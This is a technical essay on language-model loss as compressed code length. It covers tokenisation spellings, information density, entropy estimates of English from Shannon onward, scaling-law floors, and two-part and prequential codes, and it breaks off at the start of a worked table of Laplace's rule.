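Working models use tokens mainly to save computation. According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), standard tokenisers produce about a quarter as many tokens as there are bytes in the text. But they cut the number of bits by half at most, because a token ID from a large vocabulary takes 15 to 18 bits, against 8 for a byte.

The same paper goes further and trains a larger model to predict text that a small byte-level model and an arithmetic coder have compressed. With ordinary arithmetic coding, the larger model did no better than chance. It did learn once the researchers cut the text into pieces that each compressed to at most 16 bits and made each piece one token. These tokens averaged 5.3 bytes of text. Guessing at random among them would give a loss of 16 bits per token, compared with 3 or 4 for an ordinary language model, but that is only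 3 bits per byte. For the same amount of computation, models trained on these tokens had a lower loss in bits per byte than byte-level models, but they did worse than models of equal size with ordinary tokens.

### One text, many spellings

A vocabulary of word pieces usually offers several ways to write the same text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a vocabulary that contains a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. In this vocabulary, "cab" has four token spellings: cab, ca+b, c+ab and c+a+b. GPT-2 has 78 spellings for "Hello, world". The tokeniser always produces the same one, the standard spelling, so the model sees no other in training. But softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model also gives some probability to the other spellings.

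The model's probability for the text $s$ is the sum over all its spellings $T$, and the standard spelling $T^*$ is just one term:

$$P(s) = \sum_{T \to s} P(T) \;\ge\; P(T^*)$$

$$-\log_2 P(s) \;\le\; -\log_2 P(T^*)$$

The usual summed loss is the right-hand side of the second line, so it is an upper bound on the code length that the model's distribution over texts allows. If the standard spelling has 98% of a text's probability, including the other spellings would shorten the text's code by 0.03 bits. A coder that works token by token can't achieve this reduction because it must encode one particular spelling. To achieve it, the coder would have to predict bytes instead, with probabilities summed over spellings.

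Other token sequences that spell the same text usually have very low probability, because the model was not trained on them. In an example from Vieira and colleagues, GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98 after "In the kingdom of the blind, the", a loss of 0.03 bits. If the prompt instead ends with the space as a separate token, the probability of "one" drops to 0.0000005, a loss of 21 bits. So if a text is cut inside a token, the code lengths of the two parts may not add up to the code length of the whole. Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random points and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. Tokenising each fragment as it stood gave a loss of 6.94 bits per character. Summing probability over the token sequences that could cover the fragment, including those that run past the cut, reduced the loss to 0.87.

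### What the other spellings are worth

The full sum is infeasible for a long text because the number of spellings grows exponentially with length. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, estimated it from 128 sampled spellings per document, using models they had trained on news. On English news from the same source as the training text, the change in perplexity was negligible. On abstracts of scientific papers, unlike the training text, perplexity per word fell from 179.2 to 175.9. This is a drop of nearly 2% in perplexity but only 0.4% in code length, or 0.03 bits out of 7.5 per word.

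Chirkova and colleagues found similar amounts for GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. The loss per character fell by less than 0.5% on most texts, but with GPT-2 it fell by 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2% on transcribed speeches, and with BLOOM it fell by 1.3% on Basque. Long, rare words seem to account for much of the gap. For nine in ten words on Wikipedia, their sampling method gave the standard spelling more than 99.9% of the probability. The differences between languages also appear in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), which compares models' outputs on the same strings in standard and randomly chosen spellings.

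These estimates may be too low. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, agree that most of the probability lies on the standard spelling, and find that much of the rest lies on spellings that differ from it only in splitting one token in two. But they also report that sampling from a constrained language model, the general approach that Chirkova and colleagues took, often badly underestimates the total. Chirkova and colleagues had found their method accurate, but had checked it only on sentences short enough for the total to be computed exactly. Adding up the probabilities of any set of distinct spellings gives a lower bound on the total.

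By far the largest gain on record comes from Vieira and colleagues, who turned token models into byte models by tracking the most probable spellings through the text. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 0.76 to 0.64 bits per byte, and the other three models also improved by 16 to 20%. Tracking 128 groups of spellings was no better than tracking two, so nearly all the gain came from finding a better spelling than the standard one. The test used only 4,000 bytes of Wikipedia text prepared for older, word-based models, with extra spaces around punctuation and a placeholder for rare words. Such text is unusual for a model trained on ordinary web pages, and other studies also found larger gaps on unusual text.

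Hayase and colleagues found that removing tokens that could never come next in a standard spelling, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest, lowered the loss by only about 0.03% for OLMo2-1B and by slightly less for the 7B version. When they converted models to predict characters, keeping only standard spellings, the loss stayed close to the original (0.87 against 0.85 bits per character in English, and 3.43 against 3.50 in Chinese). They also note that published studies disagree about whether the probability of non-standard spellings is negligible.

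A second way to recover the lost bits is to forbid the other spellings instead of adding up their probabilities. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, point out that the standard spellings' probabilities sum to less than one over all texts. In terms of the Kraft inequality, the code reserves codewords that no encoder will send. Let $Z$ be the probability that the model produces a standard spelling when sampled without constraints. Dividing the probability of every standard spelling by $Z$ shortens every text's code by exactly $-\log_2 Z$ bits. If $Z$ is 0.9, that is 0.15 bits per text. The exact calculation is intractable, so in practice they block tokens that would make the spelling nonstandard, one step at a time, which improved the fit to unseen text for several models.

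A model that reads single bytes avoids this problem because each text has only one byte sequence. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that a token model has an equivalent byte model in theory, but querying it takes extra computation at every byte. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray et al., 2025) instead retrains token models as byte models. This took little additional training, and the resulting models came close to the best token models in ability. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports a similar conversion of a 27-billion-parameter model, which kept most of its ability but became slower because it has to make a separate prediction for every byte.

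### How evenly do people spread information?

The code length depends only on the sum of the losses, so twelve bits spread evenly over four words take the same space as twelve bits that fall mostly on one word. How the bits are distributed may matter to human readers, though. Surprisal theory, which linguists developed in the 2000s, holds that the less predictable a word is in context, the harder it is to process. It measures that difficulty by the per-token loss.

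If difficulty rises more than proportionally with surprise, a sentence is easier when its surprise is spread evenly. For example, if the effort for each word is the square of its loss, four words of 3 bits each take 36 units of effort, while words of 1, 5, 1 and 5 bits take 52, though both sentences total 12 bits. The uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers prefer the more even version when grammar gives them a choice. English speakers can say "I know that she left" or "I know she left", and the optional "that" delays a surprising clause and spreads its information over more words. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes the reasoning behind the hypothesis in terms of a channel, where a listener has limited capacity and a spike in surprisal can exceed it.

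In 2002 Dmitriy Genzel and Eugene Charniak scored English text with models that used only the few preceding words, and found that the loss rose as a document went on. They argued that this rise was evidence of a constant rate, meaning that a word's entropy given everything before it stays the same throughout the document. Earlier sentences help more to predict a word as they accumulate, so if the rate is constant, the loss of a model that doesn't use those sentences should rise.

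The argument is indirect, because the loss could also rise if the full-context rate rose or fell. Newer models can use long contexts, so researchers can measure the full-context rate directly. *Revisiting Entropy Rate Constancy in Text* (2023) did this with GPT-2 XL on news articles and found no clear evidence that the rate is constant. A constant rate would also be odd for a stationary source, because more context normally lowers the loss, as measurements of context length confirm. For the rate to stay constant, writers would have to add unpredictable content at the same pace as the growing context makes the text easier to predict.

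There is stronger evidence for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which surprisal keeps returning to an average over a whole text, than for the version in which neighbouring words have similar surprisal. *The Harmonic Structure of Information Contours* (2025) makes this distinction and cites two studies from 2021 as evidence. The variation around the average is not just noise, and fixed phrases, grammatical constructions and the organisation of a discourse may all contribute to it. *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) also tries to predict the rises and falls in long texts.

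The results also depend heavily on researchers' methods. *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?* (2024), a thesis proposal, compares surprisal from several language models with reading times and with people's ratings of how acceptable sentences sound. Surprisal predicted effort word by word, but the evidence that people prefer sentences with uniform surprisal was tentative and varied with the dataset, the language model and how the data had been filtered. Surprisal is always relative to a model, so a text with uneven surprisal under GPT-2 may have more even surprisal under a better predictor. The 2025 work on reasoning applies the hypothesis to the step-by-step reasoning written by models such as DeepSeek-R1, and tests whether sharp spikes in surprisal go with confusion and errors.

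Speech takes time, so its information rate can be stated per second. In *Different Languages, Similar Encoding Efficiency*, Christophe Coupé, Yoon Mi Oh and colleagues (2019) used recordings of 170 people reading the same short texts aloud in 17 languages. They multiplied each speaker's syllables per second by the language's average information per syllable, estimated as the entropy of a syllable given the one before it. Languages with less information per syllable tended to have faster speakers. The resulting information rate averaged about 39 bits per second and varied less between languages than speaking speed did.

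That number also depends on the predictor, and a model that sees only one previous syllable predicts poorly. Speech at 150 words per minute, with six characters per word including the space, runs at 15 characters per second. At the 0.85 bits per character that OLMo2-1B reached on written English, this is about 13 bits per second, a third of the estimate from syllables. With a better predictor, the rates could still be similar across languages, but only if the longer context removed about the same proportion of the information in each language.

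## How much of the loss is in the text and how much is the model's error?

A model's average loss on English has two parts. The first is the bits that even a perfect predictor would need, because the preceding text doesn't fully determine the next word. The second is the extra bits caused by the model's errors. The cross-entropy formula separates the two exactly, but computing either one requires the true probabilities of English, which nobody knows.

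### Entropy plus divergence

Let $p$ be the source and $q$ the model. Adding and subtracting $\log_2 p(x)$ inside the cross-entropy gives

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x) + \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first sum on the right is the entropy $H(p)$. The last is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is the model's excess loss.

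The divergence is never negative. For any positive $z$, $\ln z \le z - 1$, so

$$\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) \;=\; \sum_x q(x) - \sum_x p(x) \;\le\; 0$$

The left side is the negative of the divergence in nats. The two sides are equal only if $q$ equals $p$ everywhere. The bettor who wrongly treats eight horses as equally likely uses 3 bits per message, of which 2 are entropy and 1 is excess.

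In a language model, the split applies at every context, and the loss is the average over contexts. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" people write "all" 90% of the time, "the" 5%, "your" 3% and "that" 2%. The entropy of the next word is then 0.62 bits. The toy model gives these words probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, so its cross-entropy is 1.30 bits, of which 0.68 bits are the model's error.

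If the phrase occurs once and "all" follows, the toy model's loss is 1.18 bits, but that number alone doesn't show how much of the loss a better model could have avoided. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) makes this point about training losses in general and concludes that separating the text's uncertainty from the model's error requires asking people how predictable the next word was.

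Calibration doesn't show how much of the loss is the model's error either. A model is calibrated if the tokens to which it gives a probability of 70% come next 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that a fully calibrated model's average loss equals the average entropy of its predictions. But a model that ignores the context and predicts each token at its overall frequency is also calibrated, and its excess loss is large. For a calibrated model, the excess is the information about the next token that the context contains and the prediction leaves out.

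### An upper bound, and what breaks it

Since the divergence is never negative, any model's cross-entropy is at least the entropy of the source. A model's average loss on a long text is therefore an upper bound on the entropy rate, and a better model gives a tighter bound. The bound can fail on a short text, which may happen to consist of likely tokens and take fewer bits per token to encode than the entropy rate.

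Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, require that whoever builds the model not use the test text. Otherwise the builder could choose a model that gives the test text a probability of one and every other text zero, and we would learn nothing about English from its loss of 0 bits. Brown and colleagues note that their own figure would have been lower even if they had only limited the model to the characters or vocabulary of the test text.

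Large models train on so much of the internet that it is hard to find test text they haven't seen. Suppose the true entropy of some text is 0.80 bits per character and a model's loss on unseen text of the same kind is 0.85. If the model has memorised a tenth of the test text and predicts that part almost perfectly, its average loss falls to about 0.77, below the entropy. The code is still valid, since a decoder with the same model can recover the text. But part of the text is now stored in the model's parameters, whose size is not included in the loss.

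Valmeekam and colleagues worried that the Wikipedia text in their test was in LLaMA-7B's training data, so they repeated the test on *Legends of Texas*, a book that Project Gutenberg had posted in May 2023. The loss rose from 0.709 to 0.842 bits per character. Memorisation may account for some of the difference, but folk tales may also be harder to predict than an encyclopedia. The book dates from 1924, so parts of it could have been in the training data from other sources. *Llamazip* (2025) makes use of memorisation by treating an unusually short code as evidence that a document was in the model's training data.

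A safer test uses text written after the model's training data ended. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested public models on web pages collected in August 2026, although new pages can still contain text copied from old ones.

### Seventy-five years of estimates

In 1951 Shannon first estimated the entropy of English from tables of letter frequencies. He got 4.14 bits per letter from how common each letter is, 3.56 when the previous letter was known, and 3.3 when the previous two were known. No tables existed for longer contexts, so he had people guess the next letter instead. In one version of the experiment, they guessed letters in passages from Dumas Malone's biography of Thomas Jefferson until they were right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. When they knew the previous 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times in 100.

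The numbers of guesses in Shannon's experiment contain the same information as the text, so the entropy of their distribution, 1.3 bits, is an upper bound on the entropy per letter. The lower bound, 0.6 bits, would be the entropy if the letters still possible in each context were equally likely. Matt Mahoney, who studies text compression, objects that they obviously are not, which is why counting guesses leaves such a wide range. The sample was also small. Shannon's upper bound rises from 1.7 bits with thirteen letters known to 2.1 with fourteen, although extra context cannot raise the true entropy.

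Cover and King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, replaced guesses with bets. The player divides their capital among the 27 symbols (26 letters and the space), and the stake on the correct symbol pays 27 for 1. If the player put a fraction $b_t$ of the capital on the symbol that came at step $t$, the capital is multiplied by $27\,b_t$. Starting from a capital of 1, after $n$ symbols it is

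$$S_n = 27^n \prod_{t=1}^{n} b_t$$

so that

$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 b_t$$

The right side is the average per-token loss, with a person's bets in place of a model's probabilities. The estimate is therefore an upper bound on the entropy for any player who doesn't know the true probabilities. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) reports estimates of 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character for individual players and 1.25 for a weighted average of their bets. The players bet on only 75 characters, after reading a passage of 1,490. At 1.25 bits per character, one dollar would have grown to about $10^{79}$ dollars. Mahoney argues that such bets overstate the entropy because people put too much money on unlikely letters.

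Brown and colleagues at IBM replaced the human players with a model, trained on 583 million words, that predicted each word from the previous two. Its loss was 1.75 bits per character on the Brown Corpus, which contains 5.96 million characters of American prose printed in 1961. Predicting the words accounted for 1.61 of those bits, and spelling out unknown words, capitals and spacing accounted for the rest. The researchers called the idea behind their model "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view and invited others to beat its result.

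Teahan and Cleary pointed out that Brown and colleagues had predicted 95 different characters, while the earlier experiments had used only 27. Reducing a text to 27 characters shortened its code by about 10%. They returned to the Jefferson biography with a program that counts which letters follow each short context. Training the program on Malone's later volumes cut its loss on the last chapter of the first volume from 2.40 to 1.60 bits per character, and further changes brought it to 1.46. This is a valid upper bound on the entropy rate, but it applies more to Malone's prose than to English in general.

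| Estimate | Predictor | Text | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, 1951 | People guessing, 100 letters known | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | 0.6 to 1.3 |
| Cover and King, 1978 | People betting, bets combined | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | 1.25 |
| Brown and colleagues, 1992 | Model using the two previous words | Brown Corpus, 95 symbols | 1.75 |
| Teahan and Cleary, 1996 | Letter counts, same author | Jefferson biography, 27 symbols | 1.46 |
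| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | Wikipedia, 27 symbols | 0.71 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA-7B | *Legends of Texas*, 27 symbols | 0.84 |
| Zhong and colleagues, 2026 | Llama-3.3-70B | Reddit stories, ordinary text | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The last row converts Zhong and colleagues' 2.56 nats per token to characters. The result is higher than the LLaMA-7B figures, even though it comes from a model ten times larger. The stories are fiction with full punctuation and capitals, and many are short, so the model had less context. On *Legends of Texas*, LLaMA-7B's loss fell from 1.09 bits per character with 31 tokens of context to 0.84 with 511.

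### Does the code length ever stop falling?

Shannon thought that the entropy per letter levels off after about 100 letters of context. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026) tested this with contexts a hundred times longer in *Large language models and the entropy of English*. They used OLMo 2 1B (Allen Institute for AI), Llama 3.2 1B (Meta), Qwen3 8B (Alibaba), and their own model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on at least a hundred times less data. The nine collections of text included C4 (a large sample of web pages), two versions of Wikipedia, BBC news, stories with their summaries and analyses, and two sets of poems.

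For the main test, they took 30,000 long passages from C4 and recorded each model's loss at every position up to 4,096 tokens (2,048 for their own model). They averaged the losses at each position and converted tokens to characters.

At 100 characters of context the code lengths lay within Shannon's bounds, and they kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters without levelling off. Beyond 1,000 characters three of the models agreed almost perfectly, and the home-made model did worse but followed the same pattern. The models disagreed more below 100 characters, where one might expect spelling and grammar to make prediction easy.

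The result depended on the kind of text. Wikipedia articles needed fewer and fewer bits per character as the context grew, though the decline was slower than for web pages. Poems needed many more bits per character, and their rate seemed to level off.

The average fell for two reasons of about equal weight. As the context lengthened, OLMo 2 became almost certain (entropy close to zero) about a growing share of the next tokens, and its uncertainty about the others slowly shrank. Scheibner and colleagues found no sign that local rules of spelling or grammar produced this near-certainty at short contexts.

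They also tracked their own model's loss during training. At short contexts the loss quickly came close to its final value, while at long contexts it improved much more slowly. The model therefore learned long-range structure late, and might have found more of it with longer training.

A separate measurement, of the mutual information between pairs of characters, needed no model. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one character saves in encoding the other. In C4 it drops steeply over the first five to ten characters but remains detectable at distances of thousands, where it falls by only about a quarter each time the distance grows tenfold. Distant parts of a web page are therefore related, but the relation can arise through a chain of nearer characters, so a predictor may not need the distant text.

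Three things could make the code length fall with context even if the entropy did not. One is memorisation, because a long opening makes it easier to identify a page from the training data. Scheibner and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between genres may reflect what the models trained on, and they trained their own model on a filtered subset of C4. Another is position, because the C4 passages started within 100 characters of the beginning of each sampled string. A long context therefore also meant a late position, and later parts of long pages may be more predictable. Finally, the code length is an upper bound on the entropy, so part of the fall may be the model's excess loss shrinking as more context narrows down the kind of text.

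*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) reuses the same measurements and attributes the slow fall to a hidden grammar that governs each text, which a reader can infer more exactly from more of the text. Scheibner and colleagues similarly suggest a hidden variable, such as the topic. They add that even with that variable known, the remaining entropy would have to be below half a bit per character, because the code length of web text does not level off above that value.

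### Hilberg's conjecture

In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results and proposed that the entropy of a text of $n$ characters grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$. The entropy per character would then fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the entropy rate would be zero. Quadrupling the length of a text would only double its information. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) explains that for a stationary source, a zero entropy rate means that the entire past determines the next symbol. That sounds absurd for human writing, and Hilberg's data only went up to 100 characters.

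Most researchers now prefer a weaker version, which Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, states for the entropy of the first $n$ tokens:

$$H(X_1,\ldots,X_n) \approx hn + A n^{\beta}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

Here $h$ is the entropy rate, which may be positive, and the second term grows more slowly than the length of the text. Dębowski cites an estimate of about 0.8 for $\beta$, obtained by running a compression program on corpora of up to billions of tokens. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) calls the original conjecture too strong and cites a value of about 0.88 that varies little between languages.

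Dębowski illustrates the extra term with an artificial source called a Santa Fe process. Each token names a numbered fact and gives its value, 0 or 1. Encoding the value takes one bit when the fact first appears and none afterwards, because the facts never change. Some facts come up often and others very rarely, so new ones keep appearing, but less and less often. The bits per token approach $h$ more and more slowly and never reach it.

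Scheibner and colleagues say their curves are consistent with a zero entropy rate but fall much more slowly than the short contexts would suggest. If entropy fell with the inverse square root of context length, as Hilberg proposed, 1 bit per character at a context of 100 would become 0.1 bits at 10,000.

A slow fall with no plateau is as consistent with a positive entropy rate as with a rate of zero. For example, one source could have an entropy rate of 0.3 bits per character and an excess above it that is 0.5 bits at 100 characters and shrinks as $n^{-0.2}$. Another could have a rate of zero and fall from 0.8 bits at 100 characters as $n^{-0.102}$.

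| Context (characters) | Entropy rate 0.3 | Entropy rate 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

Up to 10,000 characters, the curves differ by at most 0.02 bits, about the size of the noise that *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* reports in the real measurements. Telling them apart would require contexts as long as a novel and a predictor good enough to use them. *Multiperiodic Processes* (2023) constructs ergodic sources with an entropy rate of zero, so the strong conjecture is mathematically coherent, although researchers generally suppose that the rate for natural language is positive.

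### The constant in a scaling law

Another way to look for the floor is to train models of many sizes and extrapolate. Scaling laws are formulas fitted to the loss of such models as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used

$$L(N,D)^{1/\beta} = D_c/D + (N_c/N)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

where $N_c$, $D_c$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers ($\beta$ is unrelated to Hilberg's exponent). This formula has no floor, and the loss goes to zero as $N$ and $D$ grow. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted what became known as the Chinchilla law:

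$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with infinite parameters and data. According to *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text.

Including a constant for the floor also changes the fitted exponent. Suppose the floor is 1.6 nats and making the model sixteen times larger halves the excess loss from 0.4 to 0.2. The excess falls as $N^{-0.25}$, where $N$ is model size, but the total falls only from 2.0 to 1.8, so fitting a formula without a floor would give an exponent of about 0.04. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, found that leaving out the constant can make exponents look less than half as large as they are.

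Barkeshli and colleagues also trained small models on random walks, in which each step depends only on the current position. The entropy of such a source is known exactly, and a model that counts transitions has an expected loss of that entropy plus a term that shrinks as $1/D$, so the constant is the true floor. For English, they doubt that the Chinchilla formula is right, because it often fits measured losses worse than other methods and has little theory behind it. They prefer to vary either model size or the amount of data, with a separate constant for each value of the one held fixed. When the amount of data is fixed, that constant also includes loss that more data would remove.

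Two formulas fitted to similar losses can imply very different floors. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports that the Chinchilla law implies a substantial floor for models trained on program code, while another formula, Farseer, implies one close to zero. The paper favours the near-zero floor, arguing that long stretches of text in a corpus usually have only one continuation. That argument is weak because random sequences have the same property. In a record of 1,000 fair coin flips, almost every run of 20 flips occurs once and so has a single continuation, yet the next flip still has an entropy of one bit.

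A fitted constant can also appear when the error has no floor. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that reconstruct a language model's internal activity from a small number of active features. A large enough network could reproduce the activity perfectly, so the researchers expected no constant, but the fit was much worse without one. They guess that some of the activity has so little structure that the error on it falls extremely slowly, which looks like a constant over the range of sizes that anyone can train. The loss on rare facts in text could behave the same way.

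Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the losses of 77 public models and 98 small character-level models on web pages from August 2026 and extrapolated a floor of 0.317 nats (0.46 bits) per byte, with a range of 0.38 to 0.48 bits. This is below Shannon's lower bound of 0.6 bits per letter, but his figure was for 100 letters of context in one biography. An extrapolated floor is also weaker evidence than a measured loss, because a real model's loss on unseen text bounds the entropy from above, whereas the true entropy could be above or below the extrapolation.

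The floor also depends on what the model receives as input. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) separates uncertainty that more context would resolve from uncertainty that would remain whatever the model was given. More parameters and training data reduce neither kind. A longer context window can reduce the first kind and so lower the floor, which means $E$ describes a particular mixture of texts at a particular context length, which is narrower than "the entropy of English".

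### Is there a true distribution?

The split into entropy and divergence assumes that a distribution $p$ generated the text. The program that generates a random walk defines such a distribution, but it is unclear what $p$ would be for English. The author of a letter may know exactly what the next sentence will say, a friend could guess some of it, and a stranger less. Each has a different distribution and therefore a different entropy for the same words. Teahan and Cleary quote Cover and King's remark that many sources generate English, each with its own entropy. *Excess entropy in natural language* goes further and says that it seems impossible to identify a correct distribution for texts at all.

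The code length does not need one, because the two-bit guarantee of arithmetic coding holds for every text, whatever process produced it. A comparison between models $q_1$ and $q_2$ on a text $x$ doesn't need $p$ either, because the difference between their code lengths is

$$\log_2 \frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)}$$

If a true distribution exists, its entropy cancels when we subtract one model's expected loss from another's, leaving the difference between their divergences from that distribution. So we can measure in bits how much better one model is than another without knowing how far either is from perfect.

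We no longer have entropy as a lower bound on the loss. *Excess entropy in natural language* replaces entropy with algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given text and then stops. This quantity is defined for a single text and needs no probabilities. Nobody can compute it in general, but any program that prints the text gives an upper bound. A language model together with the compressed text is such a program, provided we also count the model's bits.

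## How can a code pay for a model that learns as it goes?

The summed loss leaves out the bits needed to send the model, which for a large network can outnumber the bits in the compressed text. Seven billion parameters stored at 16 bits each take 112 billion bits. A two-part code includes these bits by sending the parameters first and then the text encoded with them. A prequential code avoids sending parameters by having the sender and receiver start with the same untrained predictor and train it on the text as the receiver decodes it. The predictor that encodes each item has therefore learned only from earlier items.

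### Sending the parameters first

Let $p_\theta$ be the model with parameters $\theta$, and let $L(\theta)$ be the length of the codeword for those parameters. The two-part code for data $x$ has length

$$L_{\text{two-part}}(x) = \min_\theta \left[\, L(\theta) - \log_2 p_\theta(x) \,\right]$$

The coin flips 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1, where 1 means heads, have probability $\theta^7(1-\theta)$ if the coin lands heads with probability $\theta$. That probability is highest when $\theta$ is 7/8, and a code based on that coin takes 4.35 bits, compared with 8 for a fair coin. But the receiver can't decode the flips, because the choice of coin depends on flips that haven't arrived yet.

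In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald solves this by limiting the choice to nine coins, with heads probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Naming one of them takes $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits. The best coin for these flips is 0.9, which encodes them in 4.39 bits, so the total is 7.56 bits, only slightly fewer than with the fair coin. But the 3.17 bits are needed only once, however many flips there are. For 8,000 flips with the same proportion of heads, the total would be 4,389 bits instead of 8,000.

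The sender and receiver must agree on the codewords for the parameters before anyone sees the data. Otherwise the sender could give a one-bit codeword to a model that had memorised the text.

The sender and receiver must also agree on a precision, as *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out, because an arbitrary real-valued parameter would need infinitely many digits. A finer grid of values fits the data better but needs longer codewords. The proportion of heads in $n$ flips has $n+1$ possible values, so stating it exactly takes $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. Grünwald explains that this is more precision than is useful. Probabilities that differ by much less than $1/\sqrt{n}$ predict $n$ flips almost equally well, and a grid with that spacing needs only about $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits per parameter. For a million flips, that is about 10 bits instead of 20.

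Jorma Rissanen published one of the first practical versions of arithmetic coding in 1976. In 1978 he proposed that statisticians choose the model with the shortest total code length, which is the length of the model's description plus the length of the data encoded with it. Under this rule, called the minimum description length principle, an extra parameter is worth adding only if it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the model's description. Wallace and Boulton had published a closely related method in 1968.

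The weakness of a two-part code is that its first part, which describes the model, can be short under one scheme and long under another. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that some two-part codes are universal, meaning that on any dataset they are longer than any rival two-part code by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the data. But the constant can be large, so the result is of little help with small datasets.

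### Learning from what has already arrived

Philip Dawid's *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984) introduced the prequential approach, whose name combines "predictive" and "sequential". A forecaster forecasts the next item, sees it, and then forecasts the one after. *Prequential probability* (Dawid and Vovk, 1999) states the weak prequential principle that any measure of how well the forecaster did should depend only on the forecasts made and the outcomes that followed. Two weather forecasters who gave the same chance of rain every day deserve the same score, even if one ran a simulation of the atmosphere and the other guessed. The score also shouldn't depend on what either would have forecast in different weather.

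Some natural measures violate this principle. Suppose we compared how often it rained with the probabilities a forecaster would have given for each day before seeing any weather. The record of daily forecasts doesn't contain those probabilities, and two strategies that produce the same record can differ on them. The summed loss satisfies the principle because it depends only on the probabilities the predictor gave to the items that occurred.

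Rissanen reached the same scheme independently in 1984, according to Grünwald and de Rooij (2018), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*. Dawid had proposed it as a way of making forecasts, and Rissanen as a code. If $q_t$ is the predictor that an agreed rule produces from the first $t-1$ items, the code length is

$$L_{\text{preq}}(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} -\log_2 q_t(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

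After decoding the first $t-1$ items, the receiver applies the same rule to them, obtains the same $q_t$, and decodes item $t$. The arithmetic coder needs no change.

No item influences its own forecast, so a predictor gains nothing by memorising. A model with too many parameters fits the early items closely and then predicts the next ones badly, which lengthens the code. Dawid's slides, *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, compare sequential prediction with cross-validation, where a statistician fits a model to part of the data, tests it on the rest, and then swaps the parts. Cross-validation also forecasts each item without using it, but it sometimes predicts early items from late ones, which a decoder can't do because it hasn't decoded the late items yet.

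### Every prediction rule is one distribution

A rule that changes its predictions as it learns may not look like a probability distribution over texts, but it always defines exactly one. Multiply the rule's forecasts along a sequence:

$$Q(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q_t(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

With the first $n-1$ items fixed, summing $Q$ over every possible last item leaves $Q(x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$, because the last factor sums to one. Repeating this back to the first item shows that $Q$ sums to one over all sequences of length $n$. By the Kraft inequality, there is therefore a code with lengths of about $-\log_2 Q$. Conversely, any distribution over sequences gives a forecast for each next item, provided the items so far have a probability above zero.

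Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for coin flips is a small example of a rule that learns. After $n$ flips with $h$ heads, it gives heads a probability of

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

so the first forecast is 1/2, and a head raises the next one to 2/3. Over two flips, the rule gives two heads a probability of 1/3, two tails 1/3, and each of the mixed sequences 1/6. A fair coin would give all four sequences 1/4. Learning from the first flip amounts to placing more probability on sequences that repeat, which leaves less for the others.

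### Laplace's rule on eight flips

The table shows the rule at work on 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1.

| Flip | Outcome | Probability the rule gave it | Loss (bits) | Total so far (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
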